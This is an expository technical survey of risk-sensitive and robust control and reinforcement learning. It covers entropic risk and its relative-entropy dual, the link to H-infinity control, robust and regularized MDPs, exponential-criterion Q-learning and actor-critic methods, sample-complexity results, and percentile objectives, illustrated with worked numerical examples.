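$$\max_w \left\{\frac{1}{2}\big[u^2 + (x+u+w)^2\big] - \frac{w^2}{2\theta\sigma^2}\right\} = \frac{1}{2}\left[u^2 + \frac{(x+u)^2}{1-\theta\sigma^2}\right].$$

This differs from the entropic risk only by the logarithmic term, which doesn't depend on $u$, so the best correction is the same. (If θ is negative, the other player helps the controller, and the game is cooperative.) The logarithmic term vanishes if the noise shrinks to zero while θσ² stays fixed. *Robust and Risk-Sensitive Output Feedback Control for Finite State Machines* (Baras and James, 1997) uses small-noise limits to relate the random problem to the game in systems with finitely many states.

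At θσ² = 0.5 the opponent's best gust is $w = x + u$, which doubles whatever deviation the controller leaves. A gust proportional to the deviation has the same effect as a wrong coefficient in the model of the car. Yoon, Ugrinovskii and Petersen prove a more general version in *On the worst-case disturbance of minimax optimal control*, where the worst disturbance amounts to a change in the plant's parameters. A controller designed to be cautious about noise therefore also gains some protection against model error.

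Whittle (1981) extended Jacobson's work to controllers that receive only noisy measurements. The optimal control is again linear and uses a state estimate from a modified Kalman filter. Whittle showed that a modified form of certainty equivalence still holds, and *The risk-sensitive certainty equivalence principle* (1986) develops it further.

The modified filter is unusual in that its estimates depend on the cost function. *Minimax LQG Control* (Petersen, 2006) gives the equations. Suppose a state changes only through noise, and both its variance before a measurement and the variance of the measurement noise are 1. An ordinary Kalman filter adds the reciprocals of the two variances to get 2, so the variance after the measurement is 0.5. The risk-sensitive filter subtracts θ times the weight on state errors from that sum. If this product is 0.5, the sum becomes 1.5 and the variance is 0.67.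 The filter also shifts its predictions away from the target. In the same example, if a measurement confirms an estimated deviation of 3 m/s and the controller does nothing, an ordinary filter predicts 3 m/s for the next step, while the risk-sensitive filter predicts 4 m/s.

### An average over noise and a worst case over models

The agreement between entropic risk and a game holds well beyond linear plants. Let $P$ be the nominal model, meaning the designer's probability distribution for everything uncertain, and let $Q$ be an alternative. The relative entropy

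$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = E_Q\left[\log\frac{q}{p}\right],$$

where $q$ and $p$ are the two densities, measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models agree. The dual formula is

$$\rho_\theta(Z) = \sup_Q\left\{E_Q[Z] - \frac{1}{\theta}\,D(Q\,\|\,P)\right\}.$$

Entropic risk is therefore the largest expected cost over all alternative models, after subtracting a penalty for departing from the nominal model. As θ grows, the penalty shrinks, so models further from the nominal one can attain the maximum.

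Petersen's proof takes only a few lines. Define a model $Q^*$ whose density is proportional to $e^{\theta Z}p$, which makes costly outcomes more likely. Then $\log(q^*/p) = \theta Z - \log E_P[e^{\theta Z}]$. Splitting $\log(q/p)$ into $\log(q/q^*) + \log(q^*/p)$ and averaging under $Q$ gives

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = D(Q\,\|\,Q^*) + \theta E_Q[Z] - \log E_P\big[e^{\theta Z}\big].$$

Dividing by θ and rearranging,

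$$E_Q[Z] - \frac{1}{\theta}D(Q\,\|\,P) = \rho_\theta(Z) - \frac{1}{\theta}D(Q\,\|\,Q^*).$$

The last term is never negative and is zero when $Q = Q^*$, so the left side is at most $\rho_\theta(Z)$ and reaches it at $Q^*$.

We can check both sides for a normally distributed cost $Z$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $e^{\theta Z}$ is $e^{\theta\mu + \theta^2\sigma^2/2}$, so the entropic risk is $\mu + \theta\sigma^2/2$. For the other side, multiplying the normal density by $e^{\theta z}$ and normalizing gives a normal density with the same variance and mean $\mu + \theta\sigma^2$. Shifting the mean by $m$ gives a relative entropy of $m^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which is $\theta^2\sigma^2/2$ here. Dividing by $\theta$ gives the penalty, $\theta\sigma^2/2$, and subtracting it from the shifted mean gives $\mu + \theta\sigma^2/2$ again.

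The worst model can make rare events much more likely. At θ = 0.05, it raises the probability of the breakdown that costs 100 from 1% to 60%. The expected cost is then 60.0, and subtracting the charge of 41.9 gives the same 18.1 as before. An owner who chooses θ = 0.05 therefore plans as if the chance of breakdown were 60% every week, with a fixed charge subtracted from the expected cost. Whether that is prudent depends on how much the owner trusts the 1% estimate.

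### The breakdown point

With a quadratic cost, θ can't be arbitrarily large. If the cost is $w^2$ and $w$ is normal with mean 0 and variance σ², then

$$E\big[e^{\theta w^2}\big] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-2\theta\sigma^2}} \quad\text{for } \theta < \frac{1}{2\sigma^2},$$

and the expectation is infinite from $\theta = 1/(2\sigma^2)$ on. The normal density falls like $e^{-w^2/(2\sigma^2)}$ while the weight $e^{\theta w^2}$ grows, and at the breakdown point their product stops falling. With σ² = 1, the mean cost is 1 and the entropic risk is 1.39 at θ = 0.25, 3.99 at θ = 0.49 and infinite at θ = 0.5. In the game, the opponent can now gain at least as much from a larger disturbance as it costs, so nothing limits the damage.

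When θ is past the breakdown point of every available controller, they all have infinite risk, so the criterion doesn't distinguish good controllers from bad ones. The result also depends on the noise having thin, Gaussian tails. If the probability of a large gust falls only like $e^{-|w|}$, the entropic risk of $w^2$ is infinite for every positive θ. The entropic risk of a bounded cost is always finite.

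### From LQG to H-infinity control

For a loop that runs for a long time, the breakdown point depends on the H-infinity norm, the greatest amplification of any disturbance. Suppose the noise has variance 1 at each step and the cost is half the sum of squared errors. An opponent who adds a signal $w$ incurs a penalty of $1/(2\theta)$ times the sum of its squares. If the loop amplifies $w$ by a factor $g$, the opponent gains $g^2/2$ times the same sum. The opponent's net gain can therefore grow without limit once $g$ exceeds $1/\sqrt\theta$, so the criterion can stay finite in the long run only if the H-infinity norm is at most $1/\sqrt\theta$.

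Usually many controllers keep the H∞ norm below a given bound. *State-space formulae for all stabilizing controllers that satisfy an H∞-norm bound* (1988) describes all of them using the solutions of two Riccati equations, which are quadratic equations for matrices. One of these controllers maximises an integral over frequencies called the entropy. Glover and Doyle showed in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers* (1988) that this controller is also the optimal risk-sensitive controller in the steady state.

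For a loop with one disturbance and one error signal, the long-run entropic risk per step is

$$-\frac{1}{4\pi\theta}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\log\big(1-\theta\,|G(e^{j\omega})|^2\big)\,d\omega,$$

where $|G(e^{j\omega})|$ is the amplification at frequency ω. When θ is small, the logarithm is close to $-\theta|G|^2$, so the integral averages the squared amplification over all frequencies, which is the LQG cost. Near the breakdown point, the frequency with the greatest amplification counts far more than the others.

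In a loop that halves every deviation at each step before new noise arrives, a constant push eventually produces a deviation twice its size, so the norm is 2 and the breakdown point is θ = 0.25. The risk per step rises from 0.67 for θ near 0 to 0.95 at θ = 0.2 and 1.39 at θ = 0.25, and is infinite beyond that. By the small-gain condition, any controller with finite risk at θ also keeps the loop stable under every stable model error that feeds the error signal back into the disturbance with a norm below $\sqrt\theta$. At θ = 0.25 this limit is 0.5, and it is exact, because an extra feedback of 0.5 raises the factor of one half to 1 and deviations no longer die out.

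This gives LQG designers a way to obtain the margins that Doyle showed were missing in 1978. A larger θ guarantees more tolerance, up to the point at which no controller has finite risk, while a θ close to zero guarantees very little. The guarantee covers only errors that enter where the designer placed the disturbance.

### A budget for model error

In practice a designer may find it easier to say how wrong the model could be than to name a θ. Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000), in *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints*, describe uncertainty by limiting the relative entropy between the nominal noise distribution and the real one. In the simplest case the limit is a fixed budget $d$. The dual formula then gives, for every model $Q$ within the budget and every θ,

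$$E_Q[Z] \le \rho_\theta(Z) + \frac{d}{\theta}.$$

Minimizing the right-hand side over θ gives the best bound of this kind. Petersen proves that this bound equals the true worst case whenever the worst case is finite, provided the cost has no upper limit. The designer can therefore solve an ordinary risk-sensitive problem for each θ and pick the θ that gives the lowest bound.

For a normal cost the result is $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2d}$, with $\theta = \sqrt{2d}/\sigma$. Petersen's example has a cost of $\tfrac12 w^2$, with $w$ standard normal, and a budget of $d = 0.5$. The mean cost is 0.5 under the nominal model and 1.57 in the worst case. If the only possible error were a shift in the mean of $w$, the same budget would allow a shift of 1, and the worst case would be 1. The actual worst case is higher because the relative-entropy limit also allows the variance of $w$ to increase. The worst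 model leaves the mean at zero and raises the standard deviation to about 1.77.

A fixed budget suits unknown noise better than an unknown plant, because errors in the plant model grow with the signals inside the loop. Petersen and colleagues therefore let the budget grow with the expected size of a signal $z$ that the designer chooses. The set of models then includes those with the norm-bounded errors of H-infinity control, and the problem remains solvable when the controller has only noisy measurements.

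Petersen tests this on an unstable plant with two states over 500 steps. The unknown parameter Δ₁ lies between −1 and 1, so by his equations the actuator has between 50% and 150% of its modelled effect. He finds the best value of 1/θ, 1.17, by plotting the bound. The LQG controller is slightly better at the nominal value, as it must be, but the risk-sensitive controller is much better over the whole range. The test covers only one simulated plant, and Petersen had matched the uncertainty description to the error he then tested.

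### A bound on the probability of a large cost

Entropic risk also limits how often the cost can be large. A cost of at least $t$ means that $e^{\theta Z}$ is at least $e^{\theta t}$. By Markov's inequality, for any θ > 0,

$$\Pr\{Z \ge t\} \le e^{-\theta t}\,E\big[e^{\theta Z}\big] = e^{-\theta(t - \rho_\theta(Z))}.$$

Each unit of cost beyond the entropic risk multiplies the bound by $e^{-\theta}$. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Risk-Sensitivity* (Noorani, 2023) describes risk-sensitive methods as hedging "in a probabilistic manner", and this inequality makes the description precise. The bound on the probability of the breakdown that costs 100 is 1.7% at θ = 0.05 and almost exactly the true 1% at θ = 0.5.

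One can also fix the violation probability ε and solve for the cost. With probability at least 1 − ε, the cost stays below

$$\rho_\theta(Z) + \frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\theta}.$$

This is the earlier bound on the expected cost with $d = \log(1/\varepsilon)$. The two bounds agree because restricting a model to its worst cases, which have total probability $\varepsilon$, gives a new model whose relative entropy from the original is $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The same expression therefore also bounds CVaR, with $\alpha$ in place of $\varepsilon$.

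The bound can be loose. If the cost is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, it exceeds 116.4 in 5% of cases, and the worst 5% of costs average 120.6. With the best θ, the bound on both quantities is 124.5. The bound assumes that the designer knows the nominal distribution exactly, so it has no confidence parameter δ, unlike the guarantees from random scenarios.

### What the equivalence leaves open

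The tail bound holds only under the nominal model, and small relative entropies permit large changes in the probability of rare events. A budget of 0.5 allows the mean of a normal variable to shift by one standard deviation, or the probability of a failure to rise from one in a million to 5%. The bound on expected cost accounts for such changes, but the bound on the probability of failure doesn't. If the nominal model gives an event a probability of zero, every model in which it can happen has infinite relative entropy to the nominal model, so neither bound covers the event for any θ or budget.

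The hardest practical problem is choosing θ. Wang and Chapman object that θ has only a qualitative meaning, as a rough weight on the variance. In their simulations, greater risk aversion did not always reduce the variance.

The budget and the tail bound give different values of θ. For the normal cost with a standard deviation of 10, a model-error budget of 0.5 gives θ = 0.10. Finding the level that the cost exceeds at most 5% of the time gives θ = 0.24, and for one time in a million it is 0.53. A designer must therefore decide what the guarantee should protect against before computing θ. A designer who uses a budget chooses $d$ instead of choosing θ directly, and needs evidence about how far real plants depart from the model to do so.

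## Robust decision processes and exponential utility in reinforcement learning, 1994 to 2026

Howard and Matheson's recursion needs the transition probabilities of the MDP, and a program that learns by trial and error usually has only samples. In state $s$ it took action $a$, paid a cost $c$ and arrived in state $s'$. Q-learning, the best-known way to learn from such samples, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate a fraction η of the way toward the latest evidence:

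$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\big[c + \gamma \min_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big].$$

The quantity in square brackets is the temporal difference. Outcomes appear in the samples in proportion to their probability, so the estimates converge to expected costs. Learning a more cautious policy requires a different update rule.

### Remembering the worst sample

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the expected cost with the worst-case discounted cost. His algorithm, Q̂-learning, keeps only the worst sample seen so far, as Tosatto (2018), in *Risk Aware RL*, a set of lecture slides, points out. For costs the rule is

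$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \max\big\{Q(s,a),\; c + \gamma \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\big\}.$$

The estimates start low and can only rise. The machine in the earlier example has a 1% chance each week of a breakdown that costs 100, and a service that costs 2 prevents it. After a single breakdown, the program chooses the service every week from then on. It would do the same if breakdowns happened once in a million weeks, or if the service cost 99. If costs have no upper limit, as with normally distributed gusts, every policy has an infinite worst case and the criterion can't rank them.

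However, the estimate is too low until the first breakdown, and there is a 37% chance that none occurs in the program's first 100 weeks without service. Q̂-learning therefore gives no protection against an event until the program has encountered it, and even then doesn't account for how rare the event is.

### A worst case within limits

A robust MDP restricts the worst case to models that the designer considers possible. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published the basic theory in 2005. Each state and action has a set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of possible distributions for the next state, and the robust Bellman equation is

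$$V(s) = \min_a\Big\{c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{p\,\in\,\mathcal P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s')\Big\}.$$

A computer can start with $V = 0$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

As an example, suppose a machine is either working or broken. Each week that it works, the owner can run it without service, in which case it breaks by the next week with probability $p$, or pay 1.6 for a service that prevents this. A broken machine costs 10 a week, and each week the repair succeeds with probability $q$. The discount factor is 0.9. The owner's best guesses are $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.8$, but $p$ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2 and $q$ anywhere from 0.6 to 1.

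The first pass gives a value of 0 for the working machine and 10 for the broken one. In the second pass, running costs $0.9 \times 0.2 \times 10 = 1.8$ in the worst case and the service costs 1.6, so the robust choice is the service. Further passes confirm it. The total discounted costs, starting from a working machine, are:

| Policy while the machine works | Best guess | Worst case, $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.6$ |
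|---|---|---|
| Run without service | 9.9 | 22.0 |
| Service every week | 16.0 | 16.0 |

The robust Bellman equation uses the worst distribution separately for each state and action. This is correct only if the uncertainty is independent across states and actions, an assumption called rectangularity. Suppose instead that a single unknown design feature $x$, between 0 and 1, determines both probabilities, with $p = 0.2x$ and $q = 0.6 + 0.4x$, so that a machine that breaks more often is also easier to repair. Each probability has the same range as before, but $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.6$ can no longer occur together. The worst case for running is now 15.3, at $x = 1$, so running is the better robust choice, although a designer who assumed rectangularity would still pay for the service.

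In the cruise control example, rectangularity would allow the car to weigh 1000 kg at one speed and 3000 kg at another. The bound is still valid, because the larger set contains the real one, but it can be much too conservative. The small-gain condition was too strict for a similar reason.

Without rectangularity, the worst value of $x$ has to be the same in every state, so an algorithm can't find it one state at a time. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that computing the worst-case cost of even one fixed policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets. They also showed that the problem stays tractable if the uncertainty is independent across states but not across actions, although the best policy may then have to be randomized.

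### Learning a product instead of a sum

The exponential criterion avoids the need to choose a set. If $J$ is the entropic risk of the future cost and $V = e^{\theta J}$, then costs that add up in $J$ multiply in $V$. For a process that runs indefinitely, the multiplicative Bellman equation is

$$\lambda V(s) = \min_a\; e^{\theta c(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

and the long-run entropic cost per step is $(\log\lambda)/\theta$. Since doubling $V$ changes nothing, the equation determines only the ratios between states, together with the growth factor λ. Mathematicians call this an eigenvalue problem.

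A computer can evaluate the policy of always running for the two-state machine at θ = 0.1 and the best-guess probabilities. It starts with $V = 1$ in both states, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side for that policy and divides both results by the larger one. The divisors are 2.72, 1.34, 1.24 and 1.22, approaching λ = 1.221, which gives an entropic cost of 2.0 a week. The average cost of running is only 1.1, so an owner who minimises the average never pays 1.6 for the service, but one who minimises entropic risk at θ = 0.1 always pays it.

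Taking logarithms turns the product back into a sum, which looks more like ordinary Q-learning. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, explain that this form is inconvenient for learning because the expectation is now inside a logarithm, and the average of logarithms is not the logarithm of the average. For the weekly breakdown that costs 100, with θ = 0.05, the true entropic risk is 18.1. Averaging $(1/\theta)\log e^{\theta Z}$ over single samples gives the mean, 1, because the logarithm and the exponential cancel. Averaging $e^{\theta Z}$ within batches of ten before taking the logarithm gives 5.3 on average. Averaging $e^{\theta Z}$ over all samples and taking the logarithm once, at the end, approaches the true value.

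The algorithm in Borkar's *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control* (2002) therefore moves $Q(s,a)$ toward the product $e^{\theta c}\min_{a'}Q(s',a')$ divided by a running estimate of λ. Borkar proved that it converges with probability one for finite Markov chains, by comparing the random updates with a differential equation. A year earlier he had published an actor-critic method, in which an actor adjusts the policy and a critic estimates its value. The method uses a formula for how the exponential cost changes with the policy's parameters.

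In 2002, Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier transformed the temporal differences rather than the costs. When a step costs more than expected, the program multiplies the temporal difference by $1+\kappa$, and when it costs less, by $1-\kappa$. At $\kappa = 0$ this is ordinary Q-learning, and as $\kappa$ approaches 1 it approaches the worst case. At $\kappa = 0.9$ a bad surprise counts 19 times as much as an equally large good one, and the estimate for the weekly breakdown settles at 16.1.

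That would also be the expected cost if the breakdown had a probability of 16.1% instead of 1%. *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning*, a later paper on a wider family of such rules, shows that transforming temporal differences in effect changes the transition probabilities as well as the rewards. The rule needs no exponentials, and it converges with probability one under the usual conditions. Its estimate also scales with the units of the cost. If the breakdown costs 1000 instead of 100, the estimate rises tenfold, to 161, whereas the entropic risk at θ = 0.05 rises fifty-fold.

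Over several steps, however, the transformed rule does not compute the entropic risk of the total cost, so the tail bounds for entropic risk do not apply to it. Delétang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, found a modified temporal-difference rule that does estimate entropic risk, but only for independent samples from a normal distribution.

### The same policy from two criteria

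Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and Risk-Sensitivity in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that minimising expected exponential utility is equivalent to solving a robust MDP with a penalty on deviations from the nominal probabilities. The result follows from applying the dual formula for entropic risk at every step, which gives

$$J_t(s) = \min_a\max_q\Big\{c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} q(s')\,J_{t+1}(s') - \frac{1}{\theta}\,D\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

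This is a robust Bellman equation without discounting, in which a relative-entropy penalty replaces the uncertainty set. The opponent picks $q$ separately for each state and action, so the problem is rectangular. An error that is the same in every state and for every action, such as a wrong value for the mass, is again only one of the many errors the opponent may choose.

For the two-state machine at θ = 0.1, the worst model has a 26% chance of breakdown and a 55% chance of repair, close to the limits of 20% and 60% in the robust version. Under this model, running the machine costs 3.2 a week. Subtracting the average penalty of 1.2 gives the entropic cost of 2.0 again.

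Osogami's second result concerns risk measures that the decision maker applies anew at each step. Coherent risk measures, such as CVaR, scale with the units of cost. For certain coherent measures, the equivalent robust MDP sets a firm limit on deviations, described by a concave function, instead of penalizing them.

In 2023 Runyu Zhang, Yang Hu and Na Li extended the equivalence to discounted problems and other convex penalties, under the name regularized robust MDPs. In their version, the risk measure applies to the next state's value and the discount multiplies the result. A constant θ then gives a policy that doesn't change over time, which solves the earlier difficulty with discounting. But the objective is no longer the entropic risk of the total discounted cost, so a tail bound on that total doesn't carry over directly.

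Researchers have also tried to connect the exponential criterion with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions random. Noorani and colleagues derive the maximum-entropy objective as a special case by assuming a uniform reference distribution. Their derivation applies to the risk-seeking version of the criterion, so it can't explain why a maximum-entropy policy would be robust. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, object to a similar argument because its uniform-distribution assumption fails in general. They prove the narrower result that, when the system has no noise, the optimal maximum-entropy policy also minimises a risk-sensitive cost that includes the log-probability of each action.

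### A probability bound for changed conditions

The tail bound on entropic risk holds only if the nominal model is right. Noorani and colleagues define robustness to cover other models too. They call a policy robust if its return $R$ exceeds a level ξ with probability at least 1 − ε in every environment within a budget $d$. The budget limits the relative entropy between the trajectories (sequences of states and actions) in use and those in training.

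Let $J = -(1/\theta)\log E[e^{-\theta R}]$ be the risk-adjusted return in training, and let $R_{\max}$ be the highest possible return. By the dual formula, the mean return in any environment within the budget is at least $J - d/\theta$. Because no return exceeds $R_{\max}$, low returns can't be too frequent without pulling the mean below that level. This gives

$$\Pr\{R \le \xi\} \;\le\; \frac{R_{\max} - J + d/\theta}{R_{\max} - \xi}.$$

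The inequality holds for any policy with its own $J$, and maximising $J$ makes the bound as low as possible.

The bound is often weak. Suppose a program earns at most 1 per step with γ = 0.99, so that $R_{\max}$ is 100, and that $J = 95$ and $d = 0.5$. At θ = 0.1, the probability of a return of 50 or less is at most 20%. At θ = 0.01, the bound is 110%, which is uninformative. The bound also assumes that $J$ is known exactly, so a designer who estimates $J$ from samples also needs a confidence level for the estimate.

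Noorani and colleagues tested two algorithms. The first modifies REINFORCE, which runs a whole episode and then adjusts the probability of each action in proportion to the return R that followed it. The modified version replaces R with $-(1/\theta)e^{-\theta R}$. At θ = 0.1, this weight is −3.7 after a return of 10 and −0.07 after a return of 50, so the program learns mainly by avoiding actions that preceded poor results. The second algorithm is an actor-critic method based on the multiplicative Bellman equation. With discounting, that equation is only approximate, but the approximation is good when γ is close to 1.

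In the main test, a cart has to balance a pole. The researchers trained each policy on a pole of length 0.5 and tested it on lengths from 0.2 to 0.8, in ten independent runs. Average returns were similar at the training length, but the policies trained with risk aversion stayed stable over a wider range of lengths than the ordinary ones. The ordinary actor-critic also needed 5,000 training episodes to perform about as well as the risk-averse version did after 2,000. The exact value of θ mattered little between 0 and 0.01.

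The risk-averse actor-critic improved robustness on a swinging double pendulum only for small changes in length. The risk-averse policy also came close to solving a simulated lunar landing task, with training wind of strength 5 and test winds of up to 15. The ordinary algorithm did not learn a working policy for this task, so the comparison mostly measures learning speed.

It is hard to credit the improvement to the theory, because risk-seeking versions of the algorithms also often did better than the ordinary ones, and an optimistic objective should make a policy less robust. Noorani and colleagues suggest that the exponential weights also reduce the noise in the updates, which would help both the risk-averse and risk-seeking versions.

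The probability bound also doesn't cover the cart-pole tests. The simulator is deterministic, so a pole of a different length produces trajectories that are impossible with the training pole, and the relative entropy is infinite however small the change in length. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the trained policies tolerated these changes in the tests.

### Keeping the exponentials under control

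Noorani and colleagues advise keeping θ as close to zero as possible while it still has an effect, because large magnitudes push the computations to the limits of machine precision. The standard 32-bit format can't store numbers above about $e^{88}$. For an episode with a return of 200, the risk-seeking weight at θ = −1 is $e^{200}$, which overflows, and the risk-averse weight at θ = 1 is $e^{-200}$, which rounds to zero.

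Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, measured the effect on the cart-pole task by training a neural network to estimate the exponential value $Z$ directly, at θ = ±0.1 and θ = ±1. The estimates and the gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the network) were almost zero with risk aversion and orders of magnitude too large with risk seeking. Only one of the four values of θ led to an optimal policy.

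Their remedy is to let the network output $x = \log Z$. The program still minimises the squared error between exponentials, $(e^x - e^y)^2$, where $y$ is the logarithm of the target, so it still averages before taking the logarithm. The gradient contains the factor

$$e^x(e^x - e^y) = e^{x+\max(x,y)}\,f(x,y),$$

where $f$ always lies between −1 and 1. All the danger is in the first exponential, and the program subtracts a constant from its exponent. With $x = 200$ and $y = 198$, for example, the first factor is $e^{400}$ and $f$ is 0.86. Subtracting 400 from the exponent leaves 0.86. If the program subtracts the same constant for a whole batch of samples, their relative weights stay the same. It also clips exponents that remain extreme, which does change the weights. With these changes, all four settings learned optimal policies.

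Granados and Pacheco then combined this critic with an actor that learns from stored experience. They tested it on three simulated robots that could move in either direction: a swimmer, a two-legged runner and a four-legged walker. On one side, the reward included random noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10, or 7 for the walker. This noise does not change the mean reward, so maximising the mean gives no reason to avoid it. Under the exponential criterion, each step in the noise of standard deviation 10 is equivalent to losing $50\,\theta$ of reward.

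Over ten runs per task, the new method mostly avoided the noisy side. It outperformed the actor-critic of Noorani and colleagues on all three robots. Compared with a method that penalises the variance of individual rewards, it reached similar final returns on two robots and did better on the walker. These tests measure aversion to noise, but not whether the policies still work when the robot or its surroundings change.

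Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that the stabilised updates may still fail in some settings, and users must tune θ for each task. In a separate grid-world experiment that used a plain table of exponential values without the stabilisation, the values exploded at θ = 10 and the policy never reached its goal.

### The price in samples

Even with perfect numerical precision, a program would need many samples, because the exponential criterion depends on rare, high-cost outcomes whose probabilities have to be estimated from samples that include them. At θ = 0.05, a cost of 100 has the weight $e^5 \approx 148$. If all other outcomes have zero cost, an outcome with this cost and probability 1/148 adds about 1 to the average of $e^{\theta Z}$ and raises the entropic risk from 0 to 13.8. At θ = 0.2 the weight is $e^{20}$, so an outcome with a probability of one in 485 million adds the same amount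 to the average, and a program would need hundreds of millions of trials to observe it.

Yingjie Fei and colleagues made this precise in 2020 for episodes of $H$ steps by measuring regret, the gap between the learner's policies and the best policy, summed over all episodes. Their algorithms' regret grew with the square root of the number of steps, multiplied by a factor exponential in $\theta H^2$. They also proved that every algorithm with square-root growth must have some factor exponential in $\theta$ and $H$. In 2021 they used the multiplicative form of the Bellman equation to reduce the exponent from order $\theta H^2$ to order $\theta H$.

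Regret bounds for other risk measures can also grow exponentially with the number of steps. Ruszczynski and Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning With Markov Risk Measures And Multipattern Risk Approximation*, study risk measures computed from small batches of $N$ samples at each step. Their regret bound over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is of order $H^2N^H\sqrt K$. With $N=2$ and $H=20$, the factor $N^H$ is about a million.

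For processes that run indefinitely, the earlier convergence proofs gave no rate. Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, give convergence rates for learning without a model, which they believe are the first. Their algorithms repeatedly apply the right-hand side and rescale, as in the two-state machine calculation above, but estimate each application from samples of one continuous run. To bring the expected error below $e$, they need a number of samples proportional to $1/e^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. Because of the duality with robust MDPs, the result also covers learning a policy against a relative-entropy penalty.

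The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and requires that, under every fixed policy, the system can get from any state to any other. The system must also have some chance of remaining in its current state at each step, though a small change to the sampling procedure can ensure this. If the algorithm groups states to save memory, the groups must not overlap.

The constant in front of $1/e^2$ can be very large. It depends on $J$, the number of steps after which every state has influenced every other. If costs lie between 0 and $c_{\max}$, the bound on the number of samples contains a factor of about $e^{2\theta J c_{\max}}$. With $\theta c_{\max} = 0.5$, this is about 22,000 for $J = 10$ and 485 million for $J = 20$. For Q-learning, the worst-case upper bound on $J$ grows exponentially with the number of states. Mirza and colleagues have no matching lower bound on the number of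 samples, so the algorithms may need far fewer than the upper bound.

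## Percentile and tail-risk objectives in reinforcement learning, 2010 to 2026

In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, Delage and Mannor (2010) look for policies that work for, say, 95% of the models that the data allow. Their problem is the closest counterpart in MDPs to probabilistic robust control. A robust MDP instead protects against the worst model in a set, and the exponential criterion protects against all models at once, with a penalty on the distant ones.

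### A return that most models guarantee

A designer who has estimated an MDP from data can describe the remaining uncertainty by a probability distribution over models $M$. Delage and Mannor then look for the policy π with the highest guaranteed level $y$:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_M\big\{E[G \mid M, \pi] \ge y\big\} \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

The inner expectation averages the return $G$ over the randomness within one model, and the outer probability is over which model is the real one. In the car example, an unexpectedly light car can count as a violation, but a bad week of gusts does not, because the expectation already averages over gusts. The best $y$ is a percentile of the expected return across models, or a VaR. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that the problem becomes robust optimization when the required probability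 is 1.

Delage and Mannor studied when to repair a deteriorating machine whose deterioration probabilities are uncertain. Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton (2021) later used this problem as a benchmark in *Policy Based Branch and Bound*. The two-state machine of the previous section is a small version of it. Suppose its owner considers all breakdown probabilities $p$ from 0 to 0.2 and all repair probabilities $q$ from 0.6 to 1 equally likely and independent. Running without service has an expected discounted cost of $900p/(1+9p+9q)$, which is at most 14.9 with probability 80% and at most 18.2 with probability 95%. Weekly service costs 16.0 for every $p$ and $q$. An owner who accepts ε = 20% therefore runs the machine without service, and one who insists on ε = 5% chooses weekly service. The choice changes at an ε of about 14%.

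How hard the problem is depends on what is uncertain. If only the rewards are uncertain and their errors are jointly normal, a computer can solve it efficiently. Let $x$ list how often, in discounted expectation, a policy takes each action in each state. The expected return is then $x^{\mathsf T}r$, where $r$ lists the rewards. If $r$ has mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the expected return is also normal, and the guaranteed level is

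$$\mu^{\mathsf T}x - z_{1-\varepsilon}\sqrt{x^{\mathsf T}\Sigma x},$$

with $z_{0.95} = 1.645$. The possible $x$ satisfy linear equations, so for ε up to one half this is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that standard software handles.

Under a percentile objective, the best policy may be random. Suppose a program has to choose once between two actions, and the designer estimates the average reward of each at 10, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 3. Choosing either action outright guarantees an expected reward of at least 5.07 with 95% probability. Flipping a coin raises that bound to 6.51, because the two errors partly cancel.

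These figures rely on the normal distribution. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) allows the distribution of the rewards to be uncertain as well. If the designer trusts only the mean and covariance, the factor 1.645 rises to $\sqrt{0.95/0.05} \approx 4.36$, and the coin flip guarantees just 0.75. The problem is still a second-order cone program. If the designer instead allows all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of a reference distribution (a measure of how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another), the problem also contains integer variables, which generally make it harder to solve.

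Even with normally distributed rewards, the program can be too large to solve. Ghatrani (2021), in *Percentile and inverse optimization in Markov decision processes*, applied it to bandit problems, where a player repeatedly chooses among several slot machines, each with its own state. Ten machines with five states each have almost 10 million joint states. To make the problem manageable, Ghatrani relaxed the rule that the player uses exactly one machine at a time, which gives an upper bound on the best percentile. Ghatrani then recovered playable decisions from the relaxed solution.

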